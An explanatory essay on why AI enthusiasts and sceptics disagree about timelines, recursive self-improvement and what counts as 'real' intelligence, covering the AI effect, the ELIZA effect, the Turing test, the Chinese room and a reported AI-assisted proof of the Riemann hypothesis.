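# Why AI enthusiasts and AI sceptics disagree about timelines and about what counts as "real" AI

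## The two camps and what they disagree about

People have argued about machine intelligence since the first computers, and the argument has been public since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It has two broad camps. Enthusiasts think that artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing fast and that systems with human-level ability are near or already here. Some welcome this and others dread it. Sceptics doubt that AI is as capable as people claim, or that it will change the world as soon or as much.

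*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most mental tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and the date people give for its arrival depends a good deal on how they define it. *Superintelligence* means a system far better than the most capable people at virtually every mental task. A *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, usually a median date (the forecaster thinks earlier and later are equally likely) with a range around it. *Hype* means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and attract money or attention.

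Even the word "AI" is disputed. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) traces it to a grant proposal in which John McCarthy and three colleagues needed a single name for the diverse problems they hoped to work on. She considers that it was a marketing term then and still is, since it covers chess programs, face matching, protein-structure prediction and chatbots, which have little in common.

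Most of the current argument concerns large language models. These programs learn to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and companies then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof comes with 17.4 million lines of machine-checkable code. AI systems have also found thousands of unknown security holes in widely used software. The research organisation METR measures software tasks by how long they take skilled people, and tracks the length at which leading systems succeed half the time. Citing METR's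 figures, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that this length has doubled every three to four months since 2024. AI systems still do badly at long, messy work with no clear test of success. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that when they tried AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) on open-ended research, expert reviewers flatly rejected the agents' papers.

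### Capability, pace and social effect

Arguments over whether AI is "overhyped" usually mix questions about what AI can do now, how fast it will improve, and how much and how soon it will change work, government and daily life. People who agree on one of these questions may disagree on the others.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect rapid technical progress and slow social change. Their example is a 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario "AI 2027". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" and say that his predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong, which Kokotajlo conceded. The writer Cal Newport, by contrast, denies in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can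 Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence at all, but thinks the attempt may do damage.

Much of the dispute about pace is now about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. In *The five most important debates in AI right now*, Lee and Thompson (2026) list what would have to be true for it to be close. AI would have to write better code every few months, move from narrow fixes to open-ended problems, and take over more of the engineers' work with no loss of quality. The laboratories' researchers would also have to rate its work above that of the best human coders, and outside evaluators would have to agree.

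There is some evidence for the loop in which AI speeds up its own development. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had gained as much on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) in a year as they would earlier have gained in two, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate, though that is no reason to think it false. Narayanan raised a different objection in September, to readings of a chart from Anthropic. He argued that delegating a task to AI falls short of automating it, that automating tasks falls short of automating the whole process, and that even automating the whole process need not speed up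 progress, let alone cause an explosion. Each step needs its own evidence. Ramez Naam, a futurist who is optimistic about technology and foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries, also doubts the loop, as he explains in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

Fear of AI is a poor predictor of which camp someone belongs to. *Doomers and boosters* (eNCA, 2026), a September guide to the debate from the news agency AFP, contrasts "doomers" such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Eliezer Yudkowsky with accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen. The two groups disagree bitterly about regulation. But anyone who thinks AI could kill billions of people within a few years must also expect it to become extremely capable in that time, so the doomers are enthusiasts about the pace of progress. Kapoor and colleagues similarly observe that some of the industry's strongest critics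 share the chief executives' picture of a superintelligence that overcomes every obstacle.

The AFP guide sorts people only by their hopes and fears about AI, so it groups the AI pioneer Yann LeCun with the accelerationists because he dismisses talk of existential danger. Yet LeCun is scathing about the language models that most accelerationists are counting on.

### Fisher and Severini's map

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists at Georgetown University, try to find a better way to divide the camps. They start from the 2023 statement in which Hinton and many other researchers warned of extinction from AI. They observe that the public debated whether AGI would be a blessing or a curse without first asking whether it would transform society. They call those who think it will "transformationalists" and those who do not "skeptics", and they divide each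 camp by how much uncertainty its members admit.

Strong transformationalists regard the outcome as inevitable. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1993 that technology was accelerating, that machines would design better machines, and that competition would make people stop at nothing to get there first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil added a theory of growth. A single technology follows an S-curve, with progress that is slow at first, then steep, then flat. Kurzweil holds that as each curve flattens, a steeper one takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Fisher and Severini also place Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in this group. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, say only that the transformation is likely, provided that current trends continue and superintelligence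 is technically feasible.

Weak skeptics also forecast technology over decades, but they get different answers. The physicist Theodore Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. S-curves can mislead too. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet adoption and expected adoption to level off at about 72%, but the American figure has since passed 90%. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, declined to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead. A "strong" skeptic in this sense doesn't necessarily have a low opinion of present AI.

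Fisher and Severini find three issues underlying the disagreement: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we could recognise it there, how far ahead it is sensible to forecast, and whether new ideas arrive faster than new bottlenecks. On the last issue, they argue that progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, stays steady if both grow at the same rate, and becomes the runaway growth Kurzweil expects if innovations grow faster. For the pessimistic case, they cite a 2020 finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. They conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden because they have to be right on every point, and that none of the answers can be proved scientifically.

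That burden applies more to Kurzweil than to many enthusiasts of 2026. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 is relying on current trends lasting about two more years, not on a law of history. Williams bases the enthusiasts' case on METR's measurements since 2019 and on what AI systems have already done. The race between ideas and bottlenecks is also at least partly measurable, if METR can estimate how much AI speeds up research at one company. The description of the skeptics as "a more eclectic group" united only by disbelief holds up well.

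### "Real and dangerous" or "fake and sucks"

In December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton wrote *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* for Platformer after a conference in Berkeley left him struck by the distance between people who work on AI and worry about it and people who criticise it from outside. In his summary, the insiders think that AI is "real and dangerous", while the outsiders think that it "is fake and sucks". He wrote that the outsiders believe language models predict words without understanding concepts, so they cannot lead to superintelligence; that extra data and computing power have begun to bring diminishing returns; that these limits are permanent; and that the industry will probably never earn its money back.

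Newton sided with the insiders. He pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter-trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025, and uses he had collected, such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. He thought critics were focusing on AI's worst performance while practitioners were extending the limits of what it could do.

Benjamin Riley, a sceptic who writes about education, answered within a week. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley (2024) sorted his fellow sceptics into eight wings, gave the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus his own entry, and asked whether each wing believes AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered no for seven wings and "kind of" for the eighth, a "neo-Luddite wing" of commentators such as Ed Zitron. He wrote that cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell find AI fascinating, and that many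 of them think AGI is achievable, though not by feeding language models more data. Teachers, he wrote, worry because the tools work well enough for students to skip the thinking. When Riley pressed Newton to name sceptics other than Marcus, Newton named Zitron and the blog *Pivot to AI*. Dave Karpf responded to the debate in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, where he wrote that AI is real but the hype is manufactured.

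Riley belongs to the movement he describes and has a strong incentive to present it well. Still, the people he names make it hard to maintain that Newton described sceptics in general. Newton did better on the arguments, because Marcus and the cognitive scientists Riley names do hold that bigger language models will not be enough. His labels are the problem, because "fake" is an answer to the capability question while "sucks" is a judgement of worth, and many people accept one and reject the other. They also leave out people who think AI is both oversold and dangerous.

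### What different sceptics deny

Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, denies that language models are the right method. He told Newton that AI would "definitely" improve, but that generative AI might not unless its builders added something beyond data and computing power. He has kept this view through the results of 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. He points out that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and that it relied on Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and on a library of formal mathematics that people had spent years building. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the proof to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997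 and changed little outside chess. His claim is about generality, and it would be refuted if AI systems came to do equally well where no automatic check exists.

Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru criticise both the AI industry and the way it talks. In 2021 they and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. (Aaronson used the phrase as a joke in his headline about the Riemann proof, then had to add a note because many readers thought he was sneering at the models.) In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that the year's AI hacking incidents reveal poor security, that the mathematical results were less novel than they looked, and that talk of "rogue" models moves the blame from companies to their products. The Riemann proof came after they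 wrote and makes their point about mathematics harder to sustain, although Marcus had heard of no new technique or concept in it. The proof doesn't affect their point about blame, which does not depend on how good the models are.

Some critics of the industry no longer argue about whether its claims are accurate. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, defines hype as industry-led stories that portray AI as transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. Green argues that these stories do harm by concentrating power and resources, and would do so even if every claim in them were true. Better benchmark scores therefore do not answer this criticism. This kind of criticism also divides sceptics. The education writer Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejects both the doomers' story and Narayanan and Kapoor's. She hears in their word "normal" the old message that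 technology advances in one direction and everyone must adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI will change society quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from the adoption of those products, and they expect the transformation to take decades. They count electricity as a "normal" technology, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small. By November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani were describing advanced AI as a transformative technology whose capabilities would keep improving quickly. Their views on what AI can do and how quickly it is improving are now closer to the enthusiasts' than to Bender's.

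Williams distinguishes "responsible" scepticism from other kinds. Responsible sceptics accept that AI is progressing rapidly but doubt what he calls the superintelligence perspective: the belief that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly yield systems far beyond any human, and that the world will change radically very soon afterwards. They do not call current systems stochastic parrots, deny abilities that these systems have or will plainly soon have, or announce that deep learning is about to "hit a wall" (a phrase from the title of a 2022 essay by Marcus). Nor do they assume that human thought has some ingredient that no machine could ever copy. Williams counts Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker as responsible sceptics, and leans towards this position himself.

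He then makes two concessions that many sceptics would resist. The first is that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive, so the enthusiasts might be right, and collective decisions should allow for that. The second is that the best of those arguments show at most that enthusiasts are wrong about speed and scale, not about direction. This seems a fair account of what the better-informed sceptics thought about capability and pace by late 2026. But "responsible" is a loaded word for that position. Williams's criteria concern what machines can do, and a critic such as Green, who writes about power, could satisfy all of them and still object to everything the industry is doing.

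### Company leaders, safety researchers and hobbyists

Enthusiasts are divided as well, mainly over what to do about a future they agree is coming. The boldest statements come from people who run companies. In the summer of 2026 Altman proclaimed that "the Singularity", the point at which technological change runs away from human control, had already begun, according to *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast on which Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticise such pronouncements. Another critic, Dwayne Monroe, reports in *The AGI Inquisition* (2026) that Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, greeted OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the start of the age of AGI. Both men profit if people believe them, which is a reason to look for other evidence. The mathematics and the METR measurements provide some.

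Safety researchers mostly accept the company leaders' account of AI's capability and pace, but it alarms them. Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Many who share his worry work inside the laboratories, and Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic because he thought OpenAI took the dangers too lightly. Opponents call it hypocritical to warn about the technology while selling it, and accelerationists go further, calling the doomers a well-financed "cult". Sceptics can also feel out of place among safety researchers. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares attending a conference on AGI threats to sitting through a service of someone else's religion.

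Hobbyists tend to learn about AI by using it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) mentions a 16-year-old high-school student who settled several open conjectures in combinatorics with a custom AI pipeline run from her laptop. People who have seen that happen on their own screens have few doubts left about what AI can do. But such a result is much weaker evidence of how soon hospitals, courts and offices will work differently.

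## Why machine achievements stop counting as "real" intelligence

When Marcus compared the Riemann proof to Deep Blue, he was following a pattern that predates both, called the *AI effect*. People name a task as a mark of intelligence, and engineers build a machine that does it. Anyone who looks inside the machine finds a method, with nothing in it that resembles thinking. Before long, many people decide that the task never required a mind, reclassify it as computation, and look for intelligence somewhere else.

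The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave the best-known statement of this tendency around 1970. *CV*, the résumé he kept online, records his words as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Most people instead quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, which sounds like a joke about a research field. Tesler explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine can do must be something else. He thought they treated clever animals the same way.

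In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that once a program solves a problem, people stop treating solving it as evidence of intelligence, and the solution becomes part of another field. This happened with speech recognition and reading scanned text. She called it an "odd paradox" that AI research is left with only the problems it has not solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that each time researchers work out a piece of intelligence, people call it mere computation.

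Tesler blamed human pride. Alan Turing, the mathematician who founded much of computer science, had already suggested a different cause in 1948. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) cites a report in which Turing wrote that whether we see intelligence in a thing depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing. Two people can watch the same machine, and the one who has found out its rules will not be tempted to call it intelligent. Turing's explanation ought to worry sceptics, because human brains presumably work by some method too. If finding a machine's method is enough to rule out its intelligence, a complete neuroscience would rule out ours as well.

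### Chess before and after 1997

Turing was at first happy to use chess as a test of machine intelligence. As Gonçalves recounts, two of his critics, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, challenged this in 1949, dismissing chess as unimpressive because it follows fixed rules, even though no machine could yet play a decent game.

Other people took chess much more seriously. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested in 1958 that the builder of a successful chess machine would "seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person.

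IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, but Kasparov won the match. He wrote in *Time* that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table". Douglas Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he "used to think chess required thought" but now realised it didn't. He added that Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking, as we can fly without flapping our wings. Hofstadter had thus changed his view of chess more than a year before Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997.

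Deep Blue's method was easy to explain. The machine examined about 200 million positions a second, scored them with a formula its builders had tuned with the help of grandmasters, and played the move that led to the best score it could force. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was disappointed. He wrote in *Science* that year that the machine needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player, and took this as a measure of how little his field understood about intelligence. He compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if geneticists had devoted themselves to breeding fruit flies for racing. Twenty years after the match, Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent in the way that a programmable alarm clock is. He had moved from the position of the first person in Turing's passage, who does not know the machine's rules, to that of the second, who does.

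In 2017, AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that had learned chess by playing against itself, beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Players admired its style, but few people went back to treating chess as a mark of general intelligence, which suggests that brute-force searching was not their main objection. A better objection is that a program that plays chess at champion level may be able to do almost nothing else. Deep Blue could not have explained its moves, read a newspaper or recognised a chessboard in a photograph.

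The roboticist Hans Moravec had described this problem, known as *Moravec's paradox*, in 1988. He wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because they have been refined over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because we are bad at it. Brooks argued that researchers picked the wrong tests because they took intelligence to be whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging.

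The paradox explains why chess misled people, but it's a poor basis for forecasts. Narayanan calls it a statement about "what the AI community finds it worthwhile to work on". Researchers don't work on tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or on tasks that seem hopeless for both, so the problems that remain can show a pattern that doesn't hold for tasks in general. The paradox alone doesn't justify expecting machines to stay bad at everything a toddler does well.

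### Language and mathematics

Jefferson and Polanyi wanted machines to master language, a standard that goes back at least to Descartes, who argued in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it. Language models now do this. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) starts from chatbots' apparent ability to "do" language as well as people, but treats their intelligence as an open question and examines it through animal minds, the history of testing and the role of a body. Gonçalves asks who, before chatbots could do this, would have claimed that learning and using language takes no intelligence.

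Some sceptics now object to the words used to describe AI. In spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), Norman Lewis argues that "thinks", "reasons" and "hallucinates" credit machines with abilities that nobody has shown them to have. He draws on a critique by Bender and Nanna Inie, who want people to describe what the software computes and to assign responsibility to those who build and use it. In Lewis's terms, an AI that "hallucinates" has generated an "unsupported output". Such language helps keep responsibility with a company that wants to blame its product for a security breach. But it is weak evidence about machine intelligence, since anyone can describe a correct proof or a human conversation in the same flat terms.

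The sequence was faster in mathematics. In a September 2025 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Aaronson, who reported that AI had finally reached "the most quintessentially human" of intellectual activities, as he jokingly called proving a kind of theorem about quantum computers. GPT-5 had helped him get unstuck after several wrong attempts, but he thought it almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper that was correct and good.

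The results at that stage were respectable but small. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert might have obtained any single result in a few months. Later in 2026, before the Riemann proof, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divided AI's advances into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove and new applications of known techniques.

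The objections changed as the results became much larger. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list a September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, hundreds of solutions to open questions that OpenAI released in October, and the Riemann proof in November. They argue that mathematicians have traditionally been able to understand the ideas in a proof, share them and build on them, and that millions of lines of computer code do not obviously allow this. By contrast, Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the Riemann proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest of mental endeavours.

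Part of the complaint about readability rested on a joke. Alpöge first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, and Marcus repeated that figure when he called the result "hardly elegant". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge then admitted he had padded the proof for fun and that the real figure was 60,000. That is still far too long to read, but *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that within a week of the announcement Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

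### Moved goalposts or a poor test

Enthusiasts see this history as evasion. They say that whatever a machine does, sceptics will ask for something else, so no achievement could ever persuade them. Sceptics answer that the tasks were only ever stand-ins. People took skill at chess as a sign of foresight and good judgement in general, and the sign proved unreliable when a machine could play chess but lacked that judgement. Matt Baker (2026) describes a similar problem in his own profession in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. Mathematicians value truth, understanding, beauty, usefulness and the training of young minds, and he thinks they have long used some of these as proxies for others without thinking through the differences.

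The charge that sceptics have changed their standard for intelligence also needs a named person who did so, or at least a standard that many people demonstrably held. If one critic says that machines will never play chess and another says that chess was never interesting, the sceptics as a group appear to have retreated, although neither has changed position.

Three questions help to judge whether a new criterion for "real" intelligence is justified. Did the critic state it before a machine met the old one? Is there a reason for it other than that machines fail it? Does the critic also apply it to people?

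On chess, Turing's critics easily pass the first check, since they dismissed the game as rule-bound decades before machines were good at it. Hofstadter fails it, because he had published a forecast that a world-beating program would need general intelligence and changed his mind when a counterexample appeared. But he had a good reason to change it, since Deep Blue played superb chess and could do nothing else, as anyone could verify. He also had an answer about people, which was that Kasparov reached his moves by thinking and the machine reached its moves another way. Hofstadter admitted he had been wrong about what chess requires, as people should when a test turns out to be poor.

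Jefferson did less well with his own standard. He said in 1949 that he would not accept a machine as the equal of a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that the only way to be sure of this would be to be the machine, and that the same goes for other people. With other people, we follow the polite convention that everyone thinks, without demanding such proof. A critic who demands it only of machines fails the third check.

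The strength of the complaint that the Riemann proof is unintelligible depends on what the complaint is meant to show. Mathematicians valued understanding before 2026. William Thurston argued in 1994 that unease over the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth and came from a wish for a proof that people could understand. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Terence Tao telling the International Congress of Mathematicians, months before Alpöge's announcement, that his colleagues should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion". Understanding also matters for a reason that has nothing to do with AI. A proof that nobody understands establishes one theorem, whereas an idea from it might help with fifty others. McBurnett also quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: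 "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The claim that an unintelligible proof is an *empty* triumph is harder to defend. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that many regard formal, computer-checkable proof as the gold standard, and they suggest that AI might lead mathematicians to articulate a new ideal. This is an openly acknowledged change of criterion. Mathematicians also don't apply the standard of intelligibility strictly to each other. They accept the classification of the finite simple groups, a human proof spread over thousands of journal pages that hardly anyone has read in full, though some are working on a shorter version. Intelligibility is also a standard for proofs, and need not be a good measure of the prover's intelligence. Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas that others spent decades proving, and nobody concluded that he lacked intelligence.

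Marcus has a better claim to consistency. He points to his 2024 prediction that methods relying on formal checking would help mathematics more than other fields, so his doubts about the proof's generality fit a view he already held.

### The ELIZA effect and a wider label

People also make the opposite mistake of seeing intelligence in simple programs. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It put the user's own words into ready-made questions, or fell back on phrases like "Please go on". Weizenbaum was shocked at how readily people confided in it, and later wrote that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) defines the *ELIZA effect* as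 the inclination to attribute human characteristics such as intelligence or consciousness to a system that mimics human behaviour just well enough.

Weizenbaum's choice to make ELIZA a therapist was shrewd because it hid what the program did not know. In an interview reprinted in Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he explained that a psychiatrist can ask a patient about the fishing fleet in San Francisco without seeming ignorant, because the point is to hear the patient talk. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that many users helped maintain the illusion by avoiding questions that would confuse the program. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum did not set out to build a chatbot and wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret what they read.

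Gonçalves describes the AI effect, which leads people to credit a machine with too little intelligence, as the dual of the ELIZA effect, which leads them to credit it with too much. Turing knew of both tendencies, and Gonçalves thinks this is one reason Turing wanted ordinary people as judges in his test, since experts would be inclined to explain away a machine's intelligence.

Sceptics often attribute enthusiasts' admiration for a fluent chatbot to the ELIZA effect. They are often right, because a warm conversation is weak evidence of understanding. But without independent evidence that the ability is missing, this explanation is as unfalsifiable as the charge of moving goalposts. It also doesn't apply to a computer-checked proof, whose correctness doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the program that wrote it.

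Labels can also make a technology seem more advanced than it is. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (2026), the political communication scholar David Karpf recalls an old saying that "machine learning" is what computers can already do and "artificial intelligence" is what they cannot do yet. He thinks this was roughly true of technology journalism around 2011, when new breakthroughs were called machine learning and AI was left to futurists. The distinction disappeared around 2022, and "AI" has since covered mundane, cutting-edge and still fictitious technology alike, which he finds "pretty useful for the A.I. industry".

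Karpf's example is a *New York Times* essay of October 2025 in which the writer A. J. Jacobs tried to spend 48 hours without AI. Jacobs put away his phone because Gmail filters spam with machine learning. He also found AI in the electricity grid, the water supply and the supply chains for food and clothes, and concluded in effect that he would have to collect rainwater and forage. Karpf thinks the exercise would have been trivially easy if Jacobs had given up only *generative* AI, the kind that produces text and images. In an earlier post, Karpf complained that companies call a product "A.I.-powered" when it contains a mild upgrade to existing machine learning.

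This is nearly the AI effect in reverse. Spam filters lost the name "AI" when they became reliable. Now they have it back, and newer products get unearned credit for the filters' reliability and ubiquity. Karpf argues persuasively that the broad label benefits the industry, but it can also hurt companies, for example when people hold an old scoring algorithm's failures against an unrelated chatbot. Popular usage has also narrowed. Willison (2023) posted a comment in March 2023 saying that people now took "AI" to mean generative models. Some speakers probably use the broad sense and others the narrow one, so two people can argue for a long time about whether "AI works" when one means spam filters and the other means Claude.

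### Performance or inner process

Even people who agree on the label and on what a machine has done may disagree about whether its intelligence is real. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) distinguishes *human-level* intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from *human-like* intelligence, which means thinking the way people do. Others use the two terms interchangeably, but a system could have either kind of intelligence without the other. Companies' definitions of AGI mostly concern performance, while many cognitive scientists care about process.

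Both sides can cite the founders of AI. Lewis stresses that their 1955 proposal, which gave the field its name, described only machines that *simulate* intelligence. Yet *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quotes a passage in which the same founders defined the field's goal by behaviour alone, as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent if a human behaved that way.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue for practical reasons that intelligence should be judged by process rather than performance. A high score may mean that a system has an ability, or only that it was trained on similar questions, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone. They also argue that a definition based on performance gives no guidance about what to build. The first objection is serious, although researchers can weaken it by testing systems on problems that nobody has solved before. The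 second is less convincing now, because companies have made rapid progress with little agreement about what intelligence is.

Turing's *imitation game*, from 1950, is the classic defence of judging intelligence by performance. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and proposed the game instead. He predicted that in about fifty years, average judges would identify the two correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such a test in 2025. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular kind of young person, judges took it for the human in 73% of conversations, more often than they chose the actual person. They took ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, for the human in 23%.

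Critics usually reply that the game tests the judge's gullibility, and ELIZA's score gives that some support. Gonçalves answers that Turing never meant to allow machines built to trick people. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce a planned result would be "a gross form of cheating". By that standard, the acting instructions in Jones and Bergen's experiment are questionable, and GPT-4.5 did much worse without them. Even if an experiment shows that a machine passes, it cannot settle whether passing amounts to thinking, because that depends on accepting Turing's substitution. Turing also expected that by the end of the twentieth century people would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted", but the claim is still disputed in 2026.

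The philosopher John Searle attacked the substitution in 1980 with his *Chinese room* thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to match the shapes he receives with other shapes, which he passes out and which are excellent answers. The people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since the man does everything a computer does when it runs one.

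Most critics give the *systems reply*: the man is only one component, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and notes. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, and that the English-speaking one has no special insight into the other. They add that the story is persuasive because we picture a thin rulebook and a man with a pencil, when a real rulebook would be unimaginably large. The exchange has reached a stalemate, and no test can settle it, because Searle grants from the start that the answers are perfect. For the same reason, his argument has no bearing on timelines, and someone who fully accepts it can still expect machines to outperform people at most jobs by 2028.

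Ned Block, another philosopher, proposed a simpler machine in 1981. Programmers store every sensible conversation of a given length. Whatever the judge types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It would pass a Turing test of that length, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, whether a machine is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

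The main reply is that the table would be too large to build. If a conversation lasts 100 words and only ten sensible words could come next at each point, the table would need 10<sup>100</sup> entries, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block knew this, and his argument needed only the logical possibility of such a table. But a machine that can actually exist and that copes with long, unpredictable conversations cannot be looking everything up, so its performance is evidence about its inner workings. The practical version of Block's worry is that a language model has memorised the answers to a test, and experiments can settle that case by case. If Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example, memorisation could not explain it, because there was no known proof to memorise.

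Bender made the argument about language models themselves. In a 2020 paper, she and the computational linguist Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who chat through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen anything the messages are about. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. Small talk goes well, but when the other islander, chased by a bear, asks for help making a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no idea what to reply. Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to convey, and argue that no system can learn this link from the words alone. The "stochastic parrots" paper of 2021 added that readers, as in the ELIZA effect, are so used to finding a mind behind a text that they supply the meaning themselves.

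Some of these arguments included predictions, which did poorly. Bender and Koller argued that neither GPT-2, which they tested, nor any other pure language model could complete "three plus five equals" correctly. That same year, GPT-3, which also learned only by predicting text, could add two-digit numbers. Current models also give sensible advice about bears and sticks, although many have now trained on images and on the results of running their own code, so they are no longer in the octopus's position.

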